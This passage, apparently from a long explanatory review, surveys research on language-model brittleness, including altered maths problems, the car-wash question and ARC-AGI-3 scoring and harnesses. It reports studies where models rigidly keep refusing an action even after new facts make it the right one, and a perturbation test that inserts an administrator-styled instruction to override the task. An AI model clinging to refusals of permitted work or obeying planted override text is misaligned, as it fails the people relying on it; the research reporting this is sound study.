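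Nezhurina and colleagues also tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Many of these models came out after the Alice problem was public, so they were tested on related problems, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. The table compares scores on that problem with scores on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students.

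| Reasoning model | AIME 2024, percent correct | Friends problem, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 0.3 |

Reasoning models did much better on average than ordinary ones. Across three of the related problems, the largest ordinary models scored well below 20 percent, while most medium-sized reasoning models scored between 30 and 60 percent. The developers of s1.1 had trained it on a small number of worked solutions unrelated to Alice, so its high score is some evidence that training on one kind of problem can help with another, as the early-stage reading predicts. But most reasoning models still did far better on some versions of the friends problem than on others. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent and scored above 70 percent, though Nezhurina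 and colleagues could not rule out that their training had included similar problems.

The paper appeared in January 2026, but the models it tested date from early 2025 or before. It also used only four to six versions of each problem, which Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. So few versions can show that GPT-4's success depended on the numbers, but not what about the numbers mattered.

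### Counterfactual tasks and GSM-Symbolic

An earlier paper, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), changed a rule instead of the numbers. It tested models on "counterfactual" versions of familiar tasks, such as addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 48 is 84 instead of 83. Models did better than guessing on these tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Base 9 is harder for most people too, so part of the drop may not be brittleness.

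Newer models that write out each column should find these sums easier. But a high score today would be hard to interpret, because the tasks have been public since 2023 and developers may have trained on similar ones.

GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues published in 2024, turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers, without introducing unusual rules. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that GPT-4o, and even the small Llama 3 8B, still performed well after those changes. The result that drew most attention came from adding a single clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the apples in a problem were small. This cut accuracy by up to 65 percent, as Golsefid (2026) recounts in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*.

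Golsefid took the same 100 original problems and changed them in several ways, with each change at five levels of severity. Automatic checks discarded versions whose meaning had shifted, which left 4,473 tests. For each kind of change she then found the *collapse point*, the lowest level at which the model's accuracy fell below 80 percent of its accuracy on the unchanged problems:

CP = min{ k : acc(L_k) < 0.8 × acc(L₀) }

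L₀ means the unchanged problems, and L_k means the problems at level k. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98 percent of the unchanged problems right, so it counts as having "collapsed" at the first level where it scored below 78.4 percent.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors | none | none | none | level 2 |
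| New layout | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Unneeded background | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |

Irrelevant sentences hardly affected the two stronger models, so the best-known weakness reported in GSM-Symbolic had largely disappeared from these models by 2025. We would expect this if brittleness is a sign that AI is at an early stage, but also if developers are fixing weaknesses one at a time, since this one was well known and they had good reason to work on it.

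The collapse point is convenient, but comparing models by it takes some care because each has its own threshold. Phi-4 mini could fall to 58 percent without collapsing, while o4-mini would collapse at 78 percent. The row on conflicting instructions is also debatable. At the highest levels, the added text is an instruction in an administrator's name to override the task, and a model that obeys it has arguably followed its latest instructions rather than failed at arithmetic.

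Another set of problems had no answer, and the models were supposed to point this out. All four models noticed when a necessary number was missing 92 to 95 percent of the time. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, the three larger models noticed only 7 or 8 percent of the time and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. Phi-4 mini noticed 47 percent of the time, even though it was the weakest at the ordinary problems.

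### Is an apple in this list?

Changes that should not matter can affect models' answers to even simpler questions. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models whether a word or number belonged to a set of three or four items listed in the question. They varied the items, their order, the wording and the punctuation, and used computer code instead of ordinary English in two-thirds of the questions. In total, they ran more than 60 million queries.

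Accuracy averaged 98.6 percent, ranging from 94.7 for the smallest model to 99.9 for the best. Some errors were strange. For example, Llama 3.3 70B correctly said that "East" was not in a list of hearts, clubs and spades, but got the same question wrong when spades came before clubs.

A few percent of the questions received different answers when their four items were reordered, well above the overall error rate. This comparison makes the inconsistency look worse than it is, because the share would exceed the error rate even if errors fell at random. Four items have 24 possible orders, and a wrong answer in any one of them makes a question count as inconsistent.

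The task requires only matching words, but the words' meaning also affected how five of the seven models answered, and chance is a poor explanation for this. These models were more likely to claim that an absent item was in the set if it was related to the items that were. For example, they would more readily say that a set of hearts, diamonds and clubs contained "spades" than that it contained "North".

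Hergert and colleagues required a one-word answer, so the models could not work through the list in writing. The results therefore show how models answer immediately, and reasoning models might well avoid most of these errors. An error rate of about one percent is also small compared with the drop in accuracy on the Alice problem, though it could matter in software that makes millions of such checks.

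### New information that reverses the right answer

A computer assistant normally should not shut down a running process without being asked. But if the process is ransomware encrypting the company's files, waiting is the harmful choice. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tested whether models change their choice when they learn a fact like this.

The study used 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from a safety test and added a short update to each that made a different option the right one. For comparison, it did the same with 200 ordinary commonsense questions. It then measured how often a model stuck to its old choice after the update, counting only cases in which the model had first chosen correctly.

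| Model | Stuck to old answer, safety | Stuck to old answer, commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 32.4% | 15.1% |

All 12 models were worse at adapting on safety questions, although the difference was tiny for Qwen3-32B. Accuracy before the update was a poor predictor of how well a model adapted. In dilemmas about sharing a limited resource, every model was right more than 90 percent of the time at first, but the share of cases in which a model then kept its old answer ranged from 13.7 percent for Qwen3-32B to 90 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

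Choi and Kwon examined written explanations of the failures and found that ten of the eleven models had always noted the update. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model refused that type of action whatever the circumstances. Developers train models to follow safety rules firmly, so this brittleness may come from a specific part of training rather than from a general inability to use new information.

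Some refusals may also be sensible. An attacker who wants a model to delete files could invent the kind of emergency the updates described, and some models did reject the update as a possible trick. The safety and commonsense questions also came from different collections, so one set of updates may have been clearer than the other. In an independent check of a sample, 94.3 percent of the updates worked as intended. That limits the number of faulty questions but doesn't show that the two sets were equally easy.

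### The car wash

The car-wash question alters an ordinary question about a short errand. In Wunderlich's test of February 2026, 42 of 53 models chose walking when asked once, and 33 never chose driving in ten more runs. The wrong answers cited the short distance, the fuel saved and the environment. Some right answers also had poor reasons. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the short drive.

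A survey firm asked 10,000 people the same question, with two buttons to choose from, and 71.5 percent chose driving. That is surprisingly low for a question a competent person should find easy. Many of the others probably answered without much thought, but the result still makes this one question a weak example of brittleness.

Some critics say the question is ambiguous because it doesn't mention where the car is. If the car is already at the car wash, its owner can walk there. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, replies that people in ordinary conversation assume the usual circumstances unless told otherwise, so they would assume the car is with its owner. The models' explanations also count against the objection, because they were about fuel and distance rather than a car parked somewhere else.

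A better test uses similar questions on which people agree. For *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reverses the sensible choice. They kept 100 pairs in which at least four of five human raters had agreed on each answer. Models still failed on scenarios like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination, so ambiguity can't explain the whole problem. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

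The pairs also reveal when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. A model that always recommends driving passes the car-wash test, but it will also tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues therefore measured how often a model chose the more demanding option when a hidden requirement made it necessary, then subtracted how often it did so when the requirement was removed. A perfect model would score 100 points, and one that ignores the requirement would score zero.

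| | Chose it when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 points |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models that passed all ten of Wunderlich's runs, never missed a requirement here but often applied one that didn't exist. It would have gotten full marks on a test made up only of car-wash questions. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

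Li and colleagues also measured how the distance competes with the goal. They used seven open-weight models, whose exact word probabilities outsiders can calculate, and asked about car washes at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for coffee shops, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. For each question they computed

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. If a model took proper account of the goal, its car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, the score fell with distance along nearly the same curve as the coffee-shop score, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models favoured walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

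The remaining model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash, but mainly because it had little preference for walking anywhere. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9, which makes "walk" about two and a half times as likely as "drive". The car-wash goal lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, which would bring 0.9 down to −1.6 and make "drive" about five times as likely as "walk".

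In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced either the distance or the goal in the question and compared the effects. Changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times the effect of changing the goal when the new phrase contradicted the old one, but 1.2 to 19 times when the new phrase was neutral. Because the ratio depended on the replacement phrase, they treat the result only as a sign that distance matters more, and rely on the curves.

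The models have learned that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so a reminder to think about the goal might be enough to get the right answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a prompt that makes the model write down the situation and the task before it answers. In one version of the experiment, the model correctly chose driving in 17 of 20 runs. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and as getting the person there in the three runs it got wrong.

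The remedy was also brittle. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with this prompt alone. When the experimenter put the same instructions inside longer prompts like those companies use in their products, the model was right in 6 of 20 runs with one and in none of 20 with another. Li and colleagues tried three other reminders on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved scores on the paired scenarios, by about four points.

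Newer models still fall for similar traps. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions that ask for a detailed plan to do something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5 percent, while eight of the twelve models tested scored below 30 percent. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a strong model had already failed. Like the photographs in ImageNet-A, these questions can show that a weakness exists but not how often it appears in ordinary use.

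The car-wash question still divides models. In a poll of 50 models that Opper ran after its February test, 36 of 49 votes were for walking. Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving in a single run of Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, explaining that the car had to be at the car wash. No published test seems to cover the models released in autumn 2026, which may already have been exposed to the question. In another Opper poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended taking the car and cited web pages about the car-wash test.

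## Placing a model in an unfamiliar environment without instructions

Once a changed problem is public, a high score on it may only show that a model has practised it. François Chollet addressed this difficulty more generally in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills rather than skill at any particular task.

The distinction matters because practice can make up for slow learning. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it this morning and the other has played for ten years. Counting their wins won't show who learns faster. A better test would teach them a game that is new to both and count how many rounds each needs to become good at it. On most tests a language model resembles the player with ten years' practice, because it has read a great deal about law, medicine or programming before the test begins.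 A test of learning therefore needs tasks that the model can't solve from what it has read, and it has to measure how much experience the model needs as well as whether it succeeds.

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, in 2024 to run tests based on this idea. The first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles with worked examples. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, puts the model into a small game with no explanation of the rules or the goal.

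### A game without rules or goals

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design of 135 games that the foundation's developers made by hand. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

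One of the public games is called s5i5, a name the designers chose so that it would give no clue about the game's content. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes notes that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote while playing, and these show some of how the game works. The screen contains coloured parts that can grow and shrink, and controls that change them. On the last of the eight levels, clicking the cell at (39, 4) shortens the part in colour 9, clicking at (59, 11) lengthens the part in colour 14, and clicking at (49, 18) rotates something.

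A newcomer knows none of this, so the game first tests *exploration*, which means clicking on things and comparing the screen before and after. What the designers call *modelling* is turning these observations into rules that predict what the next click will do. *Goal-setting* means picking a promising target, since no message explains which arrangement of the parts wins the level. *Planning and execution* means working out a sequence of moves and correcting it when something unexpected happens. One of Astra's plans was to extend the colour-8 part to length 3, retract the colour-10 part to length 2, and then shorten the colour-8 part to 1. The colour-8 part had to get longer before it got shorter, so a player could not just set each part to its final length.

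The designers tried to make knowledge useless in these games by banning letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They assumed only what they expected everyone to understand, for example that objects continue to exist, things fall, one shape can be inside another, and some objects pursue goals.

The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also had a program play at random, and set a limit of one win in 10,000 tries for a level. They were more lenient with first levels, which serve as tutorials. Random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 tries.

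ARC-AGI-3 gives the player new rules and goals in a fairly ordinary format. People still bring their experience of other video games to it, and models have read about video games.

### Hidden games and human players

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. Testing a commercial model means sending the games to its maker's servers, so ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data. It calls this set "semi-private" because some of the games could still leak.

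Hiding the games prevents a company from training on the test, but the company can still make thousands of its own games in the same format and train on those. The foundation wants to discount such gains, and it excludes systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 from its official ranking, but it cannot inspect what a company used to train a general model.

The foundation has also given conflicting accounts of how hard the hidden games are. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder than the public ones for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. The conflict matters because the foundation has released detailed human results only for the public games.

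To find out whether people could solve the games, the foundation invited 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they finished. They got one attempt at each game and no instructions, and staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. The designers tested 414 candidate games on about ten people each, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

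The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that at least two people won each game, not that most people win. The counts for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts, of which 145, or 42 percent, reached the end of the game. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Of the eleven who tried s5i5, four finished all eight levels and four completed two or fewer.

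Some of the others might have succeeded with more patience. Half of all failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, and the $5 bonus gave people a reason to abandon a hard game and look for an easier one.

### The scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how many actions it needs compared with people. An action is a move that affects the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. The score for one level is

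S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the human baseline, meaning the number of actions that a typical successful player took, and a is the number that the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25 percent. If it takes 100 actions, it gets 1 percent.

The designers give this second example, but it should not occur in an official test. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, which here would be 50. A completed level therefore scores at least 4 percent, and a model that needed 100 actions would score zero.

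The squaring and the count of actions are meant to penalise blind search. Without squaring, a model that wasted half its moves would still get half marks. In a trial competition in the summer of 2025, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58 percent.

The score for a game is an average that gives more weight to later levels. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on up to the last level, n:

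E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A level the model does not complete counts as zero. The final score is the mean over all games. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. The table shows the scores the rule gives for invented performances in a six-level game.

| What the model does | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Completes all six levels at the human baseline | 100% |
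| Completes the first five at the baseline, then gets stuck | 71.4% |
| Completes the first three at the baseline, then gets stuck | 28.6% |
| Completes all six with twice as many actions as the baseline | 25% |
| Completes only the first, at the baseline | 4.8% |
| Completes only the first, with three times as many actions | 0.5% |

A model that understands the whole game but plays wastefully gets about the same score as one that plays well but never gets past the third level.

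The number 1.15 in the formula limits how much credit a model gets for beating the baseline. Suppose a model needs far fewer actions than people on the first five levels but 25 percent more on the sixth, where it scores 64 percent. If no level could score above 100 percent, its total would be (15 + 6 × 0.64)/21, or 89.7 percent. If the first five levels each score the maximum of 115 percent, the total is just over 100 percent. A game's score is also capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight, so the model gets 100 percent.

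The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about the size of this credit. The text caps a level's score at 115 percent, but the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132 percent. The discrepancy doesn't affect the example, and it could matter only for a model that beats people on some levels and trails them on others.

### Objections to the score and the baseline

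The rule was stricter at launch. The baseline came from the second-best of about ten first-time players on each level, and no level could score above 100 percent. Critics objected that the second-best of ten players isn't typical, so an ordinary person would also fall well short of the "human" score.

The foundation partly accepted this. On 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), it replaced the second-best player with the median one as the baseline and raised the limit for a level to 1.15. It explained that luck had affected the old baseline. On at least one level, players had to choose before they could know which option was better, and those who guessed wrong could no longer finish in the fewest actions. ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so the strict baseline was not the main reason that models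 were doing badly.

The new baseline still doesn't quite represent the median person because, as *VISTA* (2026) notes, it includes only players who completed the level. For the last level of s5i5, it uses the four people who finished and excludes the seven who didn't. When the number of finishers is even, the foundation uses the slower of the two middle players, which makes the baseline slightly easier to meet.

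After the change, a forum user, momom2, objected more broadly that the rules guarantee people a high score and hide cases where a model plays better than people. The complaint about the human score is fair when applied to the launch slogan, which compared 100 percent for humans with less than 1 percent for AI. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is a model's average efficiency over all games. If the eleven people who tried the game s5i5 were scored as models are, they would average at most 52 percent, even with full marks for every level they completed.

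The designers say the formula follows a standard measure from robotics, which rewards a robot for reaching its destination by a short route. They squared it to separate nearly human play from wasteful play. These are good reasons for ranking models this way, but they don't make the two numbers in the slogan comparable. A model could score 0.5 percent, which sounds like total failure, by completing only the tutorial level of every six-level game, using three times as many actions as a human.

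The complaint about concealed ability is also right. A model that needs half as many actions as people do scores only slightly higher than one that needs as many, so the foundation has to report action counts separately to show the difference.

The ARC-AGI-3 games also have no familiar version on which the same model does well, so a low score isn't by itself evidence of brittleness. The score becomes relevant when the model can write expert-level software but cannot work out a small game that several out of ten untrained people can finish in about eight minutes.

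### The scores from March to November 2026

The best models scored close to zero when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.50 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40, GPT-5.4 0.20 and Grok 4.20 0.10. The record was still 1.5 percent on 1 June, according to a foundation post that szatkus shared in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The record then rose quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games | Reasoning setting |
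|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | max |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | max |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | high |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | max |

How comparable these figures are depends partly on the *harness*, the software that determines what a model can see, remember and do in a test. In March the foundation used only a fixed prompt and carried each of the model's replies over to the next turn.

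In July OpenAI disputed Sol's score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning between actions. The Decoder asked whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older connection that lacked features Claude already had. If so, part of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 came from how they were tested.

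In September the foundation introduced two harness labels, Standard and Provider Adapter. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and lets each model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. This may be much the same as the March arrangement, in which a model could put notes in its reply. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features designed by the model's maker, and Astra scored 99.9 percent with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports Sol's 7.8 percent as a Standard harness score, so the comparable Astra score is 62.7 percent.

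The comparison between Opus 5 and Astra also needs to account for reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8 percent at the same setting, which reduces the gap from about 32 points to 25.

Spending may also have affected the results. The foundation's policy limits a run to $10,000, and Opus 4.8 used about that much, but Astra's 62.7 percent run cost $26,098.

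The foundation runs each test once instead of averaging several runs, and Astra's other results give some reason to worry about this. On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose steadily from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort, but with reasoning switched off it scored 35.2 percent, about twice its low-effort score. A little reasoning may be worse than none in these games, or scores may vary by many points from run to run.

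The rise is clear despite these caveats, though the exact size of each step is much less certain. The change in scoring added about half a point, and if TNW is right that Sol and Astra used the same harness, most of the climb from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months came from the models.

Newer models have scored higher still. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4 percent in September, Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 and GPT-6.2 at 100 in November. These scores can't simply be added to the series above, because the list gives one score per model without naming the harness, and its GPT-6 score comes from the Provider Adapter. Many other new models remain far behind. On the same list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 percent, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8, and Inkling 2 Small, from November, 2.6.

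In March, a supporter of the fixed-limit reading could have cited ARC-AGI-3 as strong evidence, since every model failed at something many untrained people could do. By September, that argument no longer worked for games of this kind, unless Astra depends on a change of method that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The rise in scores fits the early-stage reading, but it also fits piecemeal repair, because ARC-AGI-3 was famous, its format was public, and companies had time and motive to train on similar games.

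### Fewer actions than the median player

ARC Prize found that the best models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Their scores therefore depend mostly on how many levels they complete, so the squaring matters less than critics feared. Before the launch, the foundation had expected the number of actions to continue to separate people from machines, because even a model that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person.

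Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. At that average, a level that took the median successful player 40 actions would take Astra about 19.

These counts come from runs with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, so they don't describe the run that scored 62.7 percent. The human players had little reason to save actions. The foundation paid them for finishing games, their time was short, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working out the result beforehand. A group paid to use as few actions as possible would probably have set a lower baseline. Still, people would have to cut their actions by about half to match Astra, and the players in the trial were free to stop and think.

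Counting actions is only one way to measure how efficiently a system learns, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that one could also count time or computing power. Astra's run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The action count also leaves out anything a model did before the test. If OpenAI trained Astra on many games of this type, some of its efficiency came from practice, as with the card player who has ten years' experience. Prior practice matters more than price under Chollet's definition, which concerns how quickly a system learns something new to it.

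The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but pointed out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules, meaning that the same move in the same position always has the same effect. A player can learn such rules once and rely on them, and can restart a level after a mistake. The Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut had neither advantage, since the traffic around them kept changing and they could not go back and try again.

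## Ruling out faults in the test

A low score is evidence of brittleness only if nothing about the test caused it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. The model and the hidden games were the same both times, so most of its failures with the first harness can't have come from an inability to work out the games.

### Competence and performance

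Psychologists often have to make this check, because babies and animals can't explain their mistakes. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes what a system knows (its *competence*) from what it does when asked to use that knowledge (its *performance*). Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when they watch puppet shows in which some objects rest on a surface and others float, they look longer at the floating ones, apparently in surprise. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and may drop their toys only because they can't yet control their hands well.

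Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

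Anyone can excuse a failure by imagining an obstacle, so the distinction helps only when a tester can remove the obstacle and run the test again. Firestone suggests doing this by giving the machine human limits or by giving people the machine's limits.

The human score also needs checking. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of human competence. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public games if scored by the same rule as models. That figure is a fairer comparison for a model's score than the 100 percent in the launch slogan.

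### What the model can remember

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8 percent, and OpenAI got 38.3 percent with its own harness, but on different games. Official scores come from the semi-private set, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* notes, while OpenAI used the public set. OpenAI also ran the official harness on the public games and got 13.3 percent, so changing the harness roughly tripled the score, which is less than the fivefold gap between 7.8 and 38.3 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also compares scores from different sets, because Opus 5's 30.2 percent comes from the semi-private games.

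With the official harness, Sol could see its recent moves and the brief accompanying notes, but not the private reasoning behind them. It therefore had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell Sol could see at most about 42 screens.

OpenAI's harness kept Sol's private reasoning and, when the conversation grew too long, replaced the old part with a summary (*compaction*). With this harness, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Over the whole public set, it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and it published only the combined effect of the two changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

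ARC Prize later ran its own tests of Astra with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Both carry notes forward, but the Provider Adapter also keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
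| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The usual comparison of 62.7 with 99.9 percent is between a score at maximum effort and one at high effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from about 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 at the low one. A worse comparison, between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8, spread widely in the press, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. There, the gain was attributed to the new model, though it came partly from the software.

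In the table's first row, the score rose by more than 60 points even though reasoning was switched off, which should have left little hidden reasoning to keep. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses presumably accounts for most of that gain. The extra memory also seems to have reduced the number of tokens Astra used (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens in the cases that Astra solved with both harnesses.

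OpenAI argues that these memory features should count as part of the system, because it trains its models with them and uses them in ChatGPT. The human players also remembered what they had been thinking, and a person who forgot it after every click would probably do badly too. François Chollet largely accepted this argument. According to The Decoder, he considers general settings fair if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, every customer can use them, and testers report the settings and the cost.

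ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. The foundation thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with those conditions. A common interface also makes companies' models easier to compare, and outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. But the line between a model and its harness moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, before OpenAI built it into o1.

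It makes sense to test for brittleness with whatever memory the system has in actual use. A company that plans to use Astra with compaction learns little from a test without it. The lower score still shows a weakness in keeping track of what Astra had learned, since its own notes apparently left out things it needed later. But the score alone would have suggested that Astra couldn't learn the games.

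### Help written for the task

A harness can also contain advice about a particular test. In an extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human players' moves, which requires no skill from the model.

The foundation also hired researchers to build more general harnesses from three public games. It then tested those harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't had access to. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0 percent on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses work on games their designers have seen and fail on unfamiliar ones.

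This pair of results doesn't fully support that conclusion. The paper doesn't list tr87 among the three games the researchers worked from, so they may not have known either game. The result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and send valid moves, so the interface didn't cause its zero on tr87. The model lacked a strategy until people supplied one.

It is less clear how to treat tools the model makes for itself. In another ARC Prize trial, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The foundation credits the result to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no computer. Still, people gave Astra no strategy in this trial, and a model like this would often be able to run code in ordinary use.

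### Long answers and impossible puzzles

Many people took *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, as proof that reasoning models can't really reason. The study used puzzles that a tester can make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

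Another was River Crossing, in which several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that present approaches might be reaching a fundamental barrier, as the fixed-limit reading predicts.

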